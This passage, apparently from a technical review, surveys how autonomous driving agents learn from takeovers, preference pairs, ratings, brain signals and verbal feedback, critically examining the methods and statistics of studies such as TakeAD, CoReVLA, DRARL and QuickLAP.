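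The supervisor is PDM-Lite, a rule-based driving program that reads the exact state of the simulated world. It runs alongside the agent and takes over when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the agent's by more than 0.2. It then drives for exactly two seconds. Liu and colleagues recorded what both the program and the agent would do during this time, and removed the few takeovers in which the program itself crashed, left the route or got stuck. They collected takeovers only in scenario types where the agent averaged below 60 points, on routes separate from the test routes.

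In each round of training, the agent first imitates the rescues mixed with all its earlier data, as in DAgger. It then trains on preference pairs from the latest rescues. In each pair, the program's action is preferred and the agent's currently most probable action is rejected. The rejected action can therefore change during training. If the agent abandons one bad path for another, the new path becomes the rejected one.

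The loss comes from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy:

−log σ(β [log π(w) − log π(l)] − γ) + log σ(−γ),

with both β and γ at 0.1. If the agent gives the program's path a probability of 5 per cent and its own favourite 40 per cent, the loss is about 0.115. Once the program's path becomes the agent's favourite, w and l are the same path and the loss is exactly zero. Training on that moment then stops, whereas PPL keeps widening the gap.

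Imitation comes before preference training to make the program's path more probable. If that path has almost no probability, training can reduce the preference loss by making the agent's favourite path less likely, and much of the freed probability may go to a third path that is no better.

Four rounds raised the agent's driving score on Bench2Drive from 61.8 to 71.4 and its success rate from 25 to 41 per cent. Its average distance from the recorded paths got slightly worse, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, so the open-loop and closed-loop results again disagreed. The agent's average driving score also rose from 68 to 77 on a test it had not trained on, in which parked cars and other obstacles hide dangers from view.

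Liu and colleagues tested the two stages separately, apparently over a single round.

| Training on takeovers | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 25.4% |
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 29.8% |
| Preferences only | 63.4 | 33.2% |
| Imitation, then preferences | 65.9 | 34.9% |

The preference stage accounts for most of the improvement in success. Adding it to imitation raised the number of successful routes by about 11 out of 220, while adding imitation before the preference stage raised it by only about four. That small gain is weak support for the claim that the agent needs imitation as a warm-up, and Liu and colleagues did not test the reverse order. The preference stage also took less computing time, at 3 hours per round compared with 15 for imitation.

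A hand-written rule raises the driving score as much as a round of this training. Like many agents trained by imitation, TakeAD's agent tends not to start again after stopping. If the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle in front, the rule presses the throttle for a second. Before any training on takeovers, this raised the driving score from 56.3 to 61.8 by getting the car further along its routes, although the car committed more infractions and its success rate did not improve. Training on takeovers brought no further progress after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the underlying agent, which detects traffic lights as objects but does not recognise whether they are red or green, information that comparing paths cannot supply.

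### CoReVLA: takeovers by people in virtual reality

*CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used human drivers as supervisors instead of a program like TakeAD's. The researchers first trained the agent, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text, on questions and answers about driving scenes, then had it drive in a simulator called CAVE. Whenever it crashed or got stuck, they replayed the scene for a driver who wore a virtual reality headset and could take over with a steering wheel and pedals. The system recorded the camera images, where the driver was looking, and the actions of both the driver and the agent. The two actions then formed a preference pair for DPO.

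In one scene, the car ahead changed lanes on a rainy road and revealed a broken-down vehicle. The agent treated the empty space as a chance to keep its speed and braked too late. The driver who took over looked mainly at the broken-down vehicle, not the car changing lanes. After training on such takeovers, the agent changed lanes early and avoided the crash. In another scene, a pedestrian stepped out from roadside bushes. The driver had already slowed down because the bushes blocked the view, and the trained agent later did the same in a Bench2Drive scenario where a pedestrian ran out in front of a stopped vehicle. These cases suggest that the agent learned something more general than how to handle the individual takeovers, but they are only examples.

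On Dev10, a selection of ten Bench2Drive routes, training on takeovers raised CoReVLA's driving score from 53.3 to 72.2 and its success rate from 20 to 50 per cent, or from two routes to five. Fang and colleagues compare this with a 35 per cent success rate for the best rival, which was measured on all 220 Bench2Drive routes. An agent with a 35 per cent chance of completing each route would complete five or more out of ten about a quarter of the time, so the result does not show that CoReVLA beats its rival.

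Dev10 is also a weak test of driving ability. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested a car that drives without sensor input, keeping a constant 5 metres per second and steering towards the next point on the route. It scored 48.6 on Dev10 and completed two of the ten routes, as many as CoReVLA did before its training on takeovers. CoReVLA scored 72.2 after that training, well above 48.6, so the improvement is probably real. But Fang and colleagues compare the agent only before and after training, so the improvement could come from the new data rather than from the use of preferences. They could have separated these effects by also training a version to imitate the same takeovers.

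Bench2Drive's comfort scores can't support the explanation both teams give for their agents' modest results, which is that safety requires braking and swerving. Across eight agents, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the comfort score and the time the car spent standing still. The score divides a drive into one-second pieces, and a stationary car passes every one. When they scored comfort per metre driven and compared agents at similar speeds, they no longer found a trade-off between comfort and driving score.

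### Learning from the seconds before a takeover

PPL, TakeAD and CoReVLA all learn from the moment of the takeover onwards. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Mistakes* that this leaves agents with too little safety margin, because the mistake usually began before the takeover. Their objection carries more weight because several of them also worked on TakeAD. It applies less to PPL, whose supervisors see a second ahead and can step in before the danger is close.

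TakeVLA, an agent by Gao and colleagues, writes a short statement of what it should do and why before it chooses a path. Nobody has demonstrated the right action for the second before a takeover, so for that second they train the agent on a warning that matches the cause, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. They give it no target for steering or speed. In a test of one round of training, this mostly widened the safety margin, as intended. The average time to collision rose from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds, while the driving score rose only from 86.7 to 87.3.

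Gao and colleagues also replace preference pairs with reinforcement learning in reconstructed takeover scenes, arguing that pairs only fit the agent to what the supervisor did. This step raised the success rate from 68.4 to 68.8 per cent, or about one more route out of 220. They did not train the same agent on preference pairs for comparison, so their argument against pairs remains untested. After three rounds, TakeVLA reached a driving score of 89.7, compared with 71.4 for TakeAD. Most of that difference comes from TakeVLA's base model, SimLingo, which scored 84.8 before any training on takeovers.

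*Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses the time before a takeover without language feedback or preference pairs. Its agent scores a set of candidate paths. Training lowers the score of the path the car was following if a takeover came within the next six seconds. It also teaches the agent to imitate ordinary driving and the human's driving after the takeover. This avoids labelling a path the car never drove as the worse one. The drawback is that if the agent drove well for five seconds and then swerved, training lowers the scores for the good driving as well as the swerve.

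## Late, unnecessary and mistaken corrections

Most methods that learn from takeovers assume that the agent was making a mistake when the supervisor stepped in, and that the supervisor then drove well. In practice, people react late, interrupt sound plans, get tired, and disagree about how to drive.

### What an agent learns from each fault

Even a short delay makes a correction harsher, because the car has less distance in which to stop. Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second with a stationary lorry 25 metres ahead. The deceleration it needs is the speed squared divided by twice the distance, which gives 2 m/s², or ordinary braking. A supervisor who starts one second later has 15 metres left and needs 3.3 m/s². After two seconds only 5 metres remain, and stopping takes 10 m/s², about the limit of a car's tyres on a dry road. An agent that copies the slowest supervisor learns to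 make an emergency stop where ordinary braking would have been enough.

More data doesn't fix late corrections. If some supervisors steer slightly too far and others not far enough, their errors cancel out over many takeovers, but if nearly all of them react late, the agent becomes more consistently late.

The harm from an unnecessary takeover depends on the method. An agent that only copies the human gets another example of acceptable driving, which is mostly harmless. But PVP gives the interrupted action a value of −1, and a preference pair marks it as the worse option, so both teach the agent to avoid an acceptable action. Xue, An and Yan describe a MetaDrive example in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, where a network trained to imitate people's decisions to intervene called for a takeover when the car was safe. They think this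 happened because people had been over-cautious near dangerous areas.

Tired supervisors do harm mainly by missing the agent's mistakes. Intervention Weighted Regression trains the agent to repeat its own driving wherever nobody took over, so it reinforces those mistakes.

Disagreement between supervisors causes problems even when they are all good drivers. If one supervisor passes a stopped van on the left and another passes it on the right, an agent that learns the average of their steering drives into the van.

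### Moving the correction earlier

*Improving While Deployed*, a study from November 2026, tried to repair late corrections from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Ten times a second, the cars' agent proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and chooses one. When a driver or safety tester takes over, the car saves the 30 seconds before and after. About 36 per cent of the takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed turn, 34 per cent lane changes and 22 per cent avoiding obstacles. Removing faulty recordings left 11,162 takeovers.

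They first construct versions of the recording in which the driver reacts sooner:

new position after s seconds = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ).

Here p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, relative to where it is now, and Δ is a shift of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. Suppose the car is moving at 10 metres per second and the driver begins to swerve 8 metres before a street sweeper. A shift of 1.5 seconds moves the swerve 15 metres back, so it begins 23 metres before the sweeper.

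Shifting the path also moves the end of the manoeuvre. If the driver returned to the lane 10 metres beyond the sweeper, the shifted path returns 5 metres before the sweeper, and a car following it would hit them. Shifted paths can also leave the road on a bend, as some do in the study's examples. The researchers discard any whose starting speed differs from the car's current speed by more than 5 metres per second, or whose heading differs by more than 30 degrees. They also add the agent's 32 plans and three randomly stretched or squeezed copies of each, in case the agent was right or the shifted paths are unusable.

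A separate network, the scorer, rates these candidates. It learns to prefer the candidate closest to what the car actually did, but moments in the six seconds before a takeover get only a tenth of the usual weight. For those moments, training also minimises

log(1 + exp(s_rec − s_alt)),

where s_rec is the score of the recorded path and s_alt is a kind of average score for the alternatives. The loss is 0.69 when the two are equal and 0.31 once the alternatives lead by 1. Nobody has to judge which alternative is best.

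This also penalizes some of the human's driving. A six-second recorded path that starts one second before a takeover, for example, contains five seconds of human driving. But the shifted copies allow the scorer to score the same correction higher when it starts sooner.

Finally, the researchers train the driving agent on the recordings. In the six seconds before a takeover, they replace the recorded path with the best candidate as the target if the candidate scores more than 0.1 higher, which happened about 34 per cent of the time. All other targets stay the same, and the scorer does not have to run in the car.

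### What the repair achieved

The researchers used Gaussian splatting to rebuild scenes from takeovers held out of training. Each agent drove the same 587 scenes in a closed-loop test. It passed a scene if its planned paths were valid and it hit no road user, obstacle or kerb. The scene counts by type below are derived from the published percentages.

| Scene type | Scenes | Deployed agent | Direct imitation | Repaired targets |
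|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

The standard error on a difference between two methods is roughly 2.5 percentage points if their results are independent. Repairing the targets beat direct imitation by 6.3 points, or 37 scenes, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Direct imitation beat the deployed agent by 4.4 points, which is less certain. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller because every method drove the same scenes, but they don't include random variation between training runs.

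Direct imitation did worse in two categories, passing five fewer scenes in which another vehicle cut in and one fewer in which the car had to get around an obstacle. Late reactions would be especially dangerous when a vehicle cuts in, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Another comparison is evidence that human recordings can mislead a preference method. When the researchers trained the scorer on pairs modelled on TakeAD's, with the recorded takeover path as the preferred one, the success rate was only 76.3 per cent.

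The improvement also depends heavily on the settings. Success was 75.9 per cent with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds instead of 2.5, and 73.2 per cent without the random variations of the agent's plans. Neither result is clearly different from that of direct imitation. If the researchers used these test scenes to choose the settings, the 81.6 per cent figure is somewhat too high. They tested the scorer's accuracy separately only on ordinary human driving, so the driving results give only indirect evidence of how well it ranks paths just before a takeover.

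Every scene came from a takeover, yet the deployed agent got through 71 per cent of them without human intervention, so some of the takeovers may have been unnecessary. But people also take over because the car is missing a turn or making them nervous, and this test counts neither as a failure. The surrounding traffic also only replays its recorded movements, which limits what a pass can show.

### Finding out why the driver stepped in

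Gao and colleagues train TakeVLA on warnings that match the cause of the coming takeover. They always know the cause because a program takes over for one of three fixed reasons:

- the agent has failed for half a second to slow behind another car when the program would have slowed;
- a collision is less than a second away at current speeds;
- the car is stuck in dense traffic after missing chances to change lanes.

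A human driver's takeover comes with no such label. Training on too many corrections made driving worse, even when the corrections were consistent and came from a program. TakeVLA drove best when data from around takeovers made up 20 per cent of the training samples and worst when it made up all of them.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, try to infer the cause of a human takeover by looking for another road user who did something the agent had rarely met in training. A network trained on the agent's past drives generates 1,000 guesses about where each road user will be one second later. If the real position has a probability below 0.01 per cent under those guesses, the method counts the behaviour as unusual. It takes the first unusual moment as the start of the problem. If there is no such moment, it treats the takeover as casual and discards it.

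After the method finds a cause, it builds a training scene that starts before the takeover. In some runs the cyclist rushes across as in the recording, and in others a reactive model controls the cyclist, who may then behave normally. Without the second kind of run, the agent might learn to stop for every cyclist.

Zhou and colleagues recreated two kinds of takeover from robotaxis in China as 200 CARLA scenes. In one kind, a cyclist or pedestrian rushes across the road, and in the other, an overtaking car cuts in sharply. They trained the agent on at most 5 per cent of the cases and then tested it on both kinds of scene, including milder versions that would show whether it was too cautious.

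| Training scenes | Crossing: passed | Crossing: collided | Cut-in: passed | Cut-in: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay of the recording | 55% | 45% | 58% | 42% |
| Start of the problem chosen at random | 49% | 12% | 50% | 35% |
| Start found by the method | 82% | 0% | 81% | 6% |

In the remaining drives, the car got stuck. With a random starting point, this happened in 39 per cent of the crossing scenes, so the low collision rate was partly due to the car not moving. The full method still left the car stuck in 18 per cent of them. When training began at the takeover, the agent hardly improved. This is stronger evidence than TakeVLA's modest gain that the useful moments to train on often come before the human acts.

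The evidence that the method can recognise unnecessary takeovers is weaker. It correctly labelled 92.5 per cent of 2,400 casual cases, but these were frames of normal driving that the researchers treated as takeovers. A driver who takes over needlessly probably does so when something looks slightly odd, which is harder to distinguish from a real problem. In another 600 cases, a planning program stood in for a driver who stopped for rubbish that the agent hadn't detected. The method correctly attributed 94.7 per cent of these takeovers to something other than the driving policy. A method that always found no fault with the agent would score 100 per cent on both tests. For real failures, Zhou and colleagues show examples but give no detection rate.

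The method's definition of a cause is also narrow. If the agent is about to miss its exit while everyone else drives normally, the method discards the takeover as casual. That could remove many of the navigation and lane-change takeovers that make up over two-thirds of the raw Chinese fleet data.

### Calibrating the teacher

Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, in *MIND MELD*, correct the human's labels before the agent learns from them. They assume each person makes consistent errors, such as always turning the wheel too far or half a second late. To measure these habits, they show people recorded drives in a simulator and ask them to steer as the car should have. A planning program has already worked out the right steering for these drives.

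A network learns to predict each person's error at each moment from their steering shortly before and after it, and from a numerical summary of their style. The later steering matters for people who react late, since their steering half a second later may be a response to the current moment.

The network was trained on data from 76 people. Another 42 people did the calibration and taught a simulated car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles. Calibration improved their labels by 37.6 per cent. With calibration, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with ordinary DAgger, and people rated the calibrated method as less work. The advantage tended to be larger for people who responded later, but the correlation was only 0.36, so lateness accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in the advantage between people.

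The participants steered a car that did not respond to them, as in ordinary DAgger, so calibration may help less with takeovers. They were mostly students in their early twenties. Schrum and colleagues expect people's habits to change over longer periods, but tiredness could change them within an afternoon.

Calibration also depends on having one right answer. A planning program can supply one for a task like reaching a ball, but people may reasonably differ over how much room to leave a cyclist. If the program leaves less room than the teacher wants, calibration will treat the teacher's preference as an error.

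### Asking for a judgement instead of a rescue

Xue, An and Yan's method (ICLR 2025) relies less on the human's timing and driving. A second agent, called the gate, decides when to ask for help. The human says whether the request was justified, drives for a fixed number of steps, and then says whether this rescue was better than the previous one. The gate learns from both answers.

The driving agent never copies the human. It receives −1 for an action just before a request for help and 0 for everything else, so it can't learn clumsy driving from a clumsy rescue. HACO's agent would not move when it received a flat penalty for every takeover, and the same could happen here if the gate never triggered a request for help when the car was stationary. Xue and colleagues intend the human to get the agent out of places where it is stuck as well as out of danger.

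They prove a lower limit on how well the car drives during training, when control passes between the agent and the human:

J(shared) ≥ max{J(human), J(agent)} − 2ε / (1 − γ)².

J is expected total reward, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest error in the reward the gate learned from people's comparisons. At γ = 0.99, the subtracted term is 20,000 × ε. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 100. The limit is therefore uninformative unless ε is below 0.005, and few learned rewards are likely to be that accurate everywhere.

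Xue and colleagues tested the method in MetaDrive and on simulated robots, with trained programs of varying skill and with inexperienced people. They report safer training and better final driving than earlier methods. But the method assumes people's judgements are accurate even when their driving is not. This is plausible when people choose the better of two rescues, and they can answer without time pressure. A nervous supervisor, however, may approve needless requests for help as readily as they would have taken over.

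### Do supervisors need expertise?

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, reach a more encouraging conclusion about human faults. They tested a method called Hug-DRL with 40 people and concluded that teachers need no particular skill or driving experience. The agent learns from a written reward and also imitates the human's steering during takeovers. An earlier version of the paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, gives the weight on imitation as

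w = λ^k × (max[exp(Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a_n)), 1] − 1),

where a_h is the human's action, a_n the agent's, k the number of drives so far, and λ slightly below 1. If the agent's value function rates the human's action 0.5 higher than its own, the weight is 0.65, before the gradual reduction by λ^k. If it rates the human's action lower, the weight is zero and the agent does not imitate it.

Using the agent's value function to judge corrections protects the agent from bad ones only if that function is good, and it is least reliable early in training. The function is also learned from a reward that covers obstacles, road edges, smooth steering and crashes. If the human steers further from a cyclist out of courtesy, the agent may ignore the correction because the reward doesn't account for courtesy.

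Wu and colleagues conclude that proficiency doesn't matter, based on a comparison between two groups of ten people. One group had driving licences and at least 30 minutes' practice in the simulator. The other had no practice, and five of its members had no licence. The average reward during training, where higher is better, was −0.21 with the practised group and −0.48 with the other. They report a p-value of 0.11.

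A p-value of 0.11 from 20 people cannot show that two groups are equivalent. It also doesn't seem to fit the other figures. If the standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.17 describe differences between teachers, the gap between the group means is larger than either one. An ordinary t-test would then give a p-value of about 0.001, which suggests that practice did matter.

The task was also narrow, since people could only steer and all the training took place on one stretch of two-lane road. The rewards came from drives in which people were still helping, so the results do not show how well agents taught by beginners drive alone. In CARLA, Shi and colleagues found that corrections from inexperienced drivers worked nearly as well as those from experienced ones, which gives some support to Wu and colleagues' conclusion. But neither result shows that careless or badly timed corrections are harmless.

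However, Wu and colleagues' own tests on unfamiliar roads hint that some human guidance can do harm. Hug-DRL's agent completed every drive, while an agent trained without human guidance completed 84.6 per cent. Agents trained with two older methods of human guidance did worse, completing 76.9 and 65.3 per cent. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers suggest that poor human actions may have disrupted the training. The three percentages match 22, 20 and 17 successes in 26 drives, so the evidence of harm is weak.

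The experiment also tested breaks as a remedy for tiredness. The ten practised people supervised one agent continuously and another for only 30 of every 100 drives, with the screens off in between. They found supervising with breaks less demanding, and their share of control fell from 25 to 15 per cent of steps. On drives without human help, the average reward was −0.42 with breaks and −0.26 without them (p = 0.064). Breaks may therefore slow learning a little, though this too is uncertain.

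### Programs in place of people

Many of these problems disappear when researchers replace the human with a program. Cai and colleagues did this in many of their experiments with PPL and AIM, and TakeAD and TakeVLA learned from the rule-based PDM-Lite. Gao and colleagues chose PDM-Lite because it is consistent, drives well and can supervise at scale. A program also lets researchers repeat an experiment exactly, so they can more easily tell which part of a method is responsible for its results.

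Results obtained with a program as the supervisor do not always carry over to people, and the ranking of methods may change. In the PPL study they carried over fairly well. PPL stayed far ahead of PVP, although both did worse with students than with the program. HG-DAgger, however, was level with PVP when a network supervised but far behind when people did, although those studies differed in other ways too.

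Programs that give corrections also have faults. PDM-Lite, which supervises TakeVLA's agent, reads the exact state of the simulated world, so it may correct the agent by braking for a pedestrian whom the agent's camera can't see. Gao and colleagues think this gap in information is probably why TakeVLA's safety margin stopped growing after the first round of training. PDM-Lite also fails about one in six Bench2Drive routes when it drives alone. TakeVLA's agent does better than PDM-Lite on routes that test emergency braking and traffic signs, but much worse on those that test overtaking and merging.

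Researchers can add errors to a program's corrections, but the type of error matters. Jiang and colleagues replaced up to a quarter of their program's corrections with random actions, and their agent still drove well. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but people's corrections tend to be consistently late. Schrum and colleagues came closer to human behaviour by first testing their method on artificial teachers that consistently over-corrected, under-corrected, or responded too early or too late. Using delays measured in real drivers would make such tests even more realistic, but would not show how often people stop paying attention after the car has driven for an hour without a mistake.

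## Comparisons, ratings and verbal feedback

People can pick the better of two recorded drives without quick reactions or a steering wheel, whereas a supervisor who takes over has to notice trouble in time and then drive well. But choosing between drives doesn't specify a steering angle, so a separate step is needed to work out what the agent should change.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

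The usual solution is a reward model, a network that gives each moment of a drive a score. Nobody supplies the correct scores. The program adds them up into a total for each drive, R, and training adjusts the network until the totals predict people's choices. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two totals into the probability that a person prefers drive A to drive B:

P(A preferred) = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

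where σ, as in PPL's loss, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For each comparison, training minimises −log of the probability that the formula gave to the person's actual choice.

Suppose two clips show the agent passing a cyclist, and the model's totals are 2 for the clip with a wide gap and 1 for the clip with a narrow one. The predicted probability that a person prefers the wide gap is σ(2 − 1), or 0.73. If the person chooses the wide gap, the loss is 0.31, and training moves the totals slightly further apart. If the person chooses the narrow gap, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the totals closer together, 2.7 times as hard. If people choose the wide gap nine times in ten, the totals settle about 2.2 apart.

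The agent then trains by reinforcement learning, with the model's scores as all or part of its reward. Preference pairs from takeovers usually train the agent directly, but a reward model can also score drives that no person has seen. However, the agent may find drives that score well but that people would dislike.

Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the scores. Adding 0.1 to every moment's score raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preference between them doesn't change. But the agent's behaviour may change greatly. If every moment's score is slightly positive, the agent can increase its total by prolonging the drive, and if every score is slightly negative, it can do so by ending the drive early, even with a crash. Designers therefore have to set the level in some other way, for example by writing in a penalty for crashing.

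The question annotators answer affects what the model learns. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) asks them to choose the drive with the more ethically appropriate actions, whereas earlier researchers asked which drive looked more realistic.

### Judging whether traffic looks real

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2023) used comparisons to improve the simulated traffic around an agent, not the agent itself. In its method, TrafficRLHF, an existing traffic model generated five versions of each of 500 recorded scenes, and people with driving experience picked the most realistic. Each choice produced four preference pairs, one for each version that wasn't chosen. If all five looked wrong, the labeller could reject them, and the real recording became the preferred version.

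The researchers then retrained the traffic model on its original objective plus the learned reward. They kept the original objective to keep the model from optimising the reward at the expense of everything else. When the model was set to avoid collisions, as it had been when generating the scenes for labelling, the average share of vehicles in a scene that crashed or left the road fell from 27 to 5 per cent. When it instead guided vehicles to set destinations, the share fell only from 39 to 34 per cent, and the vehicles' accelerations became less like those in real recordings. The same reward model also reduced the failure rates of two other traffic models, which had generated none of the labelled scenes, from 31 to 23 per cent and from 39 to 22 per cent.

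Realistic traffic should include some crashes, as Montali and colleagues pointed out, but a quarter of the vehicles in a scene is far too many, so the drop in crashes probably made the traffic more realistic. The direct evidence about human preference is weaker, because Cao and colleagues measured preference with the reward model's score, which the traffic had been trained to improve. They also saw signs of overfitting in the reward model, and used a version trained on 200 labelled scenes although 400 were available.

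### Asking for the reason as well

A comparison does not show why the person preferred one drive. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) therefore had people tick reasons for their choice, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". Their reward model has one output for the score and another for the reasons. Both use the same internal features, so learning to predict the reasons also shapes the scores.

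The task was much simpler than road driving. A simulated robot crossed open ground in two dimensions and had to avoid stationary obstacles. The researchers collected 350 comparisons and trained four versions of the reward model, some of which penalised large scores and sudden changes in score between steps. Each robot trained on a written reward plus the learned one, which had a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators then compared the resulting drives without knowing which robot had produced them.

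| Reward model trained on | Reached the goal (weight 0.1 / 0.2) | Chosen by annotators (weight 0.1 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 67% / 65% | 33% / 23% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73% / 68% | 65% / 67% |
| Comparisons and score penalty | 75% / 82% | 68% / 82% |
| All three | 78% / 73% | 67% / 80% |

The robot reached the goal 67.5 per cent of the time with the written reward alone, so a reward learned from comparisons alone brought no improvement. Adding reasons helped, but the score penalty helped at least as much and requires no extra input from people. The main problem may have been that 350 comparisons are too few to determine the scores well, and either addition constrains them. The robots drove in only four test layouts, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

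### Inferring a reward from brain signals

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain feedback from people's brain activity without asking for it. They recorded this activity with scalp electrodes while participants drove in CARLA with a virtual reality headset, steering wheel and pedals. In the main task, participants followed a car that braked without warning. An unexpected event typically produces a peak in the signal, known as the P3, 300 to 500 milliseconds later. The researchers recruited 32 people but excluded 12 because of motion sickness or too little engagement with the task.

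A small network then learned to predict from the camera view whether a moment would produce a strong response. It was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The network's prediction replaces the signal, so nobody has to wear electrodes while the agent trains. At each step the agent loses up to one point, depending on how likely a strong response is. It also receives a written reward, which includes a penalty of 100 for a collision.

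For comparison, the researchers built an ordinary reward model. Three people compared 2,000 pairs of two-second clips, which took about 10 hours. The table gives the average CARLA driving scores from five training runs. The second task was a left turn through traffic that did not give way.

| Reward | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward only | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| With reward model from comparisons | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
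| With predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

Comparisons and brain signals both probably helped with emergency braking, but the results don't show that brain signals work better, because the gap between the two is small relative to the spread. At least one published figure also looks wrong. The brain-signal agent's route completion in the braking task is given as 85 ± 43 per cent, but numbers between 0 and 100 with a mean of 85 can't have a standard deviation that large.

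The P3 is also a doubtful measure of what people want. It reflects surprise and mental effort, so a car braking ahead can produce a P3 even if the agent is driving perfectly. The participants were driving, not judging an agent's driving. Penalising predicted surprise may teach an agent to keep its distance from cars that could brake suddenly, but it can't teach the agent that a passenger dislikes its cornering. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor works only for the scenario it was trained on.

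### Rating each moment

*ReNeg and Backseat Driver* (Beck, Papakipos and Littman, 2019) collected a rating between −1 and 1 for each action instead of a single score for the whole drive. A person did all the driving, so the agent never had to make dangerous mistakes to learn. The hour of data consisted of 20 minutes of good driving, 20 minutes of deliberate swerving and 20 minutes of drifting to one side of the road and returning.

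For the bad driving, the rater turned a steering wheel to show which way the steering should change and by how much. The program converted a correction of size c into a rating of 1 − c if it was in the same direction as the driver's steering, and −c if it was in the opposite direction. Training then minimised

f × (θ − θ̂)²,

where f is the rating, θ the driver's steering and θ̂ the agent's. With f at 1 this is ordinary behaviour cloning. A lower positive rating makes the agent copy the action less strongly, and a negative one pushes the agent away from it.

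The conversion discards useful information. A driver who turns left 0.3 too little gets a rating of 0.7, while one who turns 0.3 too far gets −0.3, although the errors are the same size. A negative rating also doesn't show which direction to change the steering. For example, the driver might steer 0.3 to the right when the correct action is to steer left. If the agent would steer 0.4 to the right, moving away from the driver's action makes it steer even further right.

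The bad examples were still useful. On average over three training runs, the agent that learned from them stayed on the road more than 1.5 times as long as an agent that copied only the positively rated actions. The task was only lane following in a simulator.

### Explaining what was wrong with a path

Words can identify an error more precisely than a rating. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback-Guided Autonomous Driving*, trained an agent built on a language model to describe its own errors. The agent receives an image from a front camera and plans ten positions for the next 2.5 seconds. During training, a program compares this plan with the exact state of the simulated world and writes a sentence for each fault it finds. It checks for five kinds of fault:

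- a collision with a vehicle;
- a collision with a pedestrian;
- a traffic light violation;
- a large deviation from the planned route;
- a large deviation from the expert's path.

One criticism, for example, warns of a collision with a vehicle after 1.5 seconds and gives the vehicle's position. The agent receives the image and its faulty plan, and learns to produce both the criticism and a corrected path. To predict the criticism, it has to find the vehicle in the image that its plan would hit, which copying the expert's path does not directly require.

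Training with this feedback raised the agent's driving score from 72.5 to 81.6 and its route completion from 87 to 98 per cent in two CARLA towns not used in its training. The version with feedback apparently also trained for ten more passes through the data, which may explain part of the gain. A program generated all of the feedback, so the feedback reflects the program's standard of good driving. A safe path that differs from the expert's counts as a fault, as it does under displacement error.

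In *Learning Autonomous Driving Tasks via Human Feedbacks with Large Language Models*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write short driving programs in CARLA and used verbal feedback from human drivers to improve them. The system stores good programs and retrieves them later. With 50 stored programs, it matched agents that had trained extensively by reinforcement learning.

### Showing what a steering correction was about

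A physical correction specifies an action precisely but leaves the reason for it ambiguous. If a person steers away from a traffic cone, the car gets further from the cone, but it also leaves the middle of its lane and may approach a puddle. A learner trained only on the steering may infer that the person wanted to drive closer to the puddle.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use speech to resolve this ambiguity. Their car scores possible paths by a weighted sum of up to six features, such as distance to cones, position in the lane and speed. After a correction, one language model identifies which features the person's words concern. Another suggests how much each weight should change and how confident it is. For each feature, the program then calculates

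change in weight = (v × d + m) / (k × v + 1).

Here d is how much the steering correction changed the feature, m is the change in weight that the words suggest, v is the uncertainty of that suggestion, and k is how resistant the weight is to change. This resistance is low for features the words refer to and high for all others.

Suppose the correction changes both the cone feature and the lane feature by 0.5. Steering alone would change both weights by 0.5. If the person also says "Steer clear of the cone", the cone feature might have m = 2, v = 0.1 and k = 1, so its weight changes by 1.86. The lane feature might have m = 0, v = 10 and k = 100, so its weight changes by only 0.005. If the person says "Stay away!" instead, the uncertainty is high. The cone weight changes by 0.55 with m = 1, v = 10 and k = 1, so the steering largely determines the result.

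Abi Nader and colleagues report that QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned weights by over 70 per cent compared with learning from steering alone or from simpler combinations of steering and words. This figure comes from simulated feedback with six prepared phrases. On a road with a cone and a puddle, QuickLAP's error was 0.08, compared with 0.59 for steering alone and 0.30 when words only selected the relevant features. In the most complex scene, its error was 0.21, about the same as using the suggestions from the words alone.

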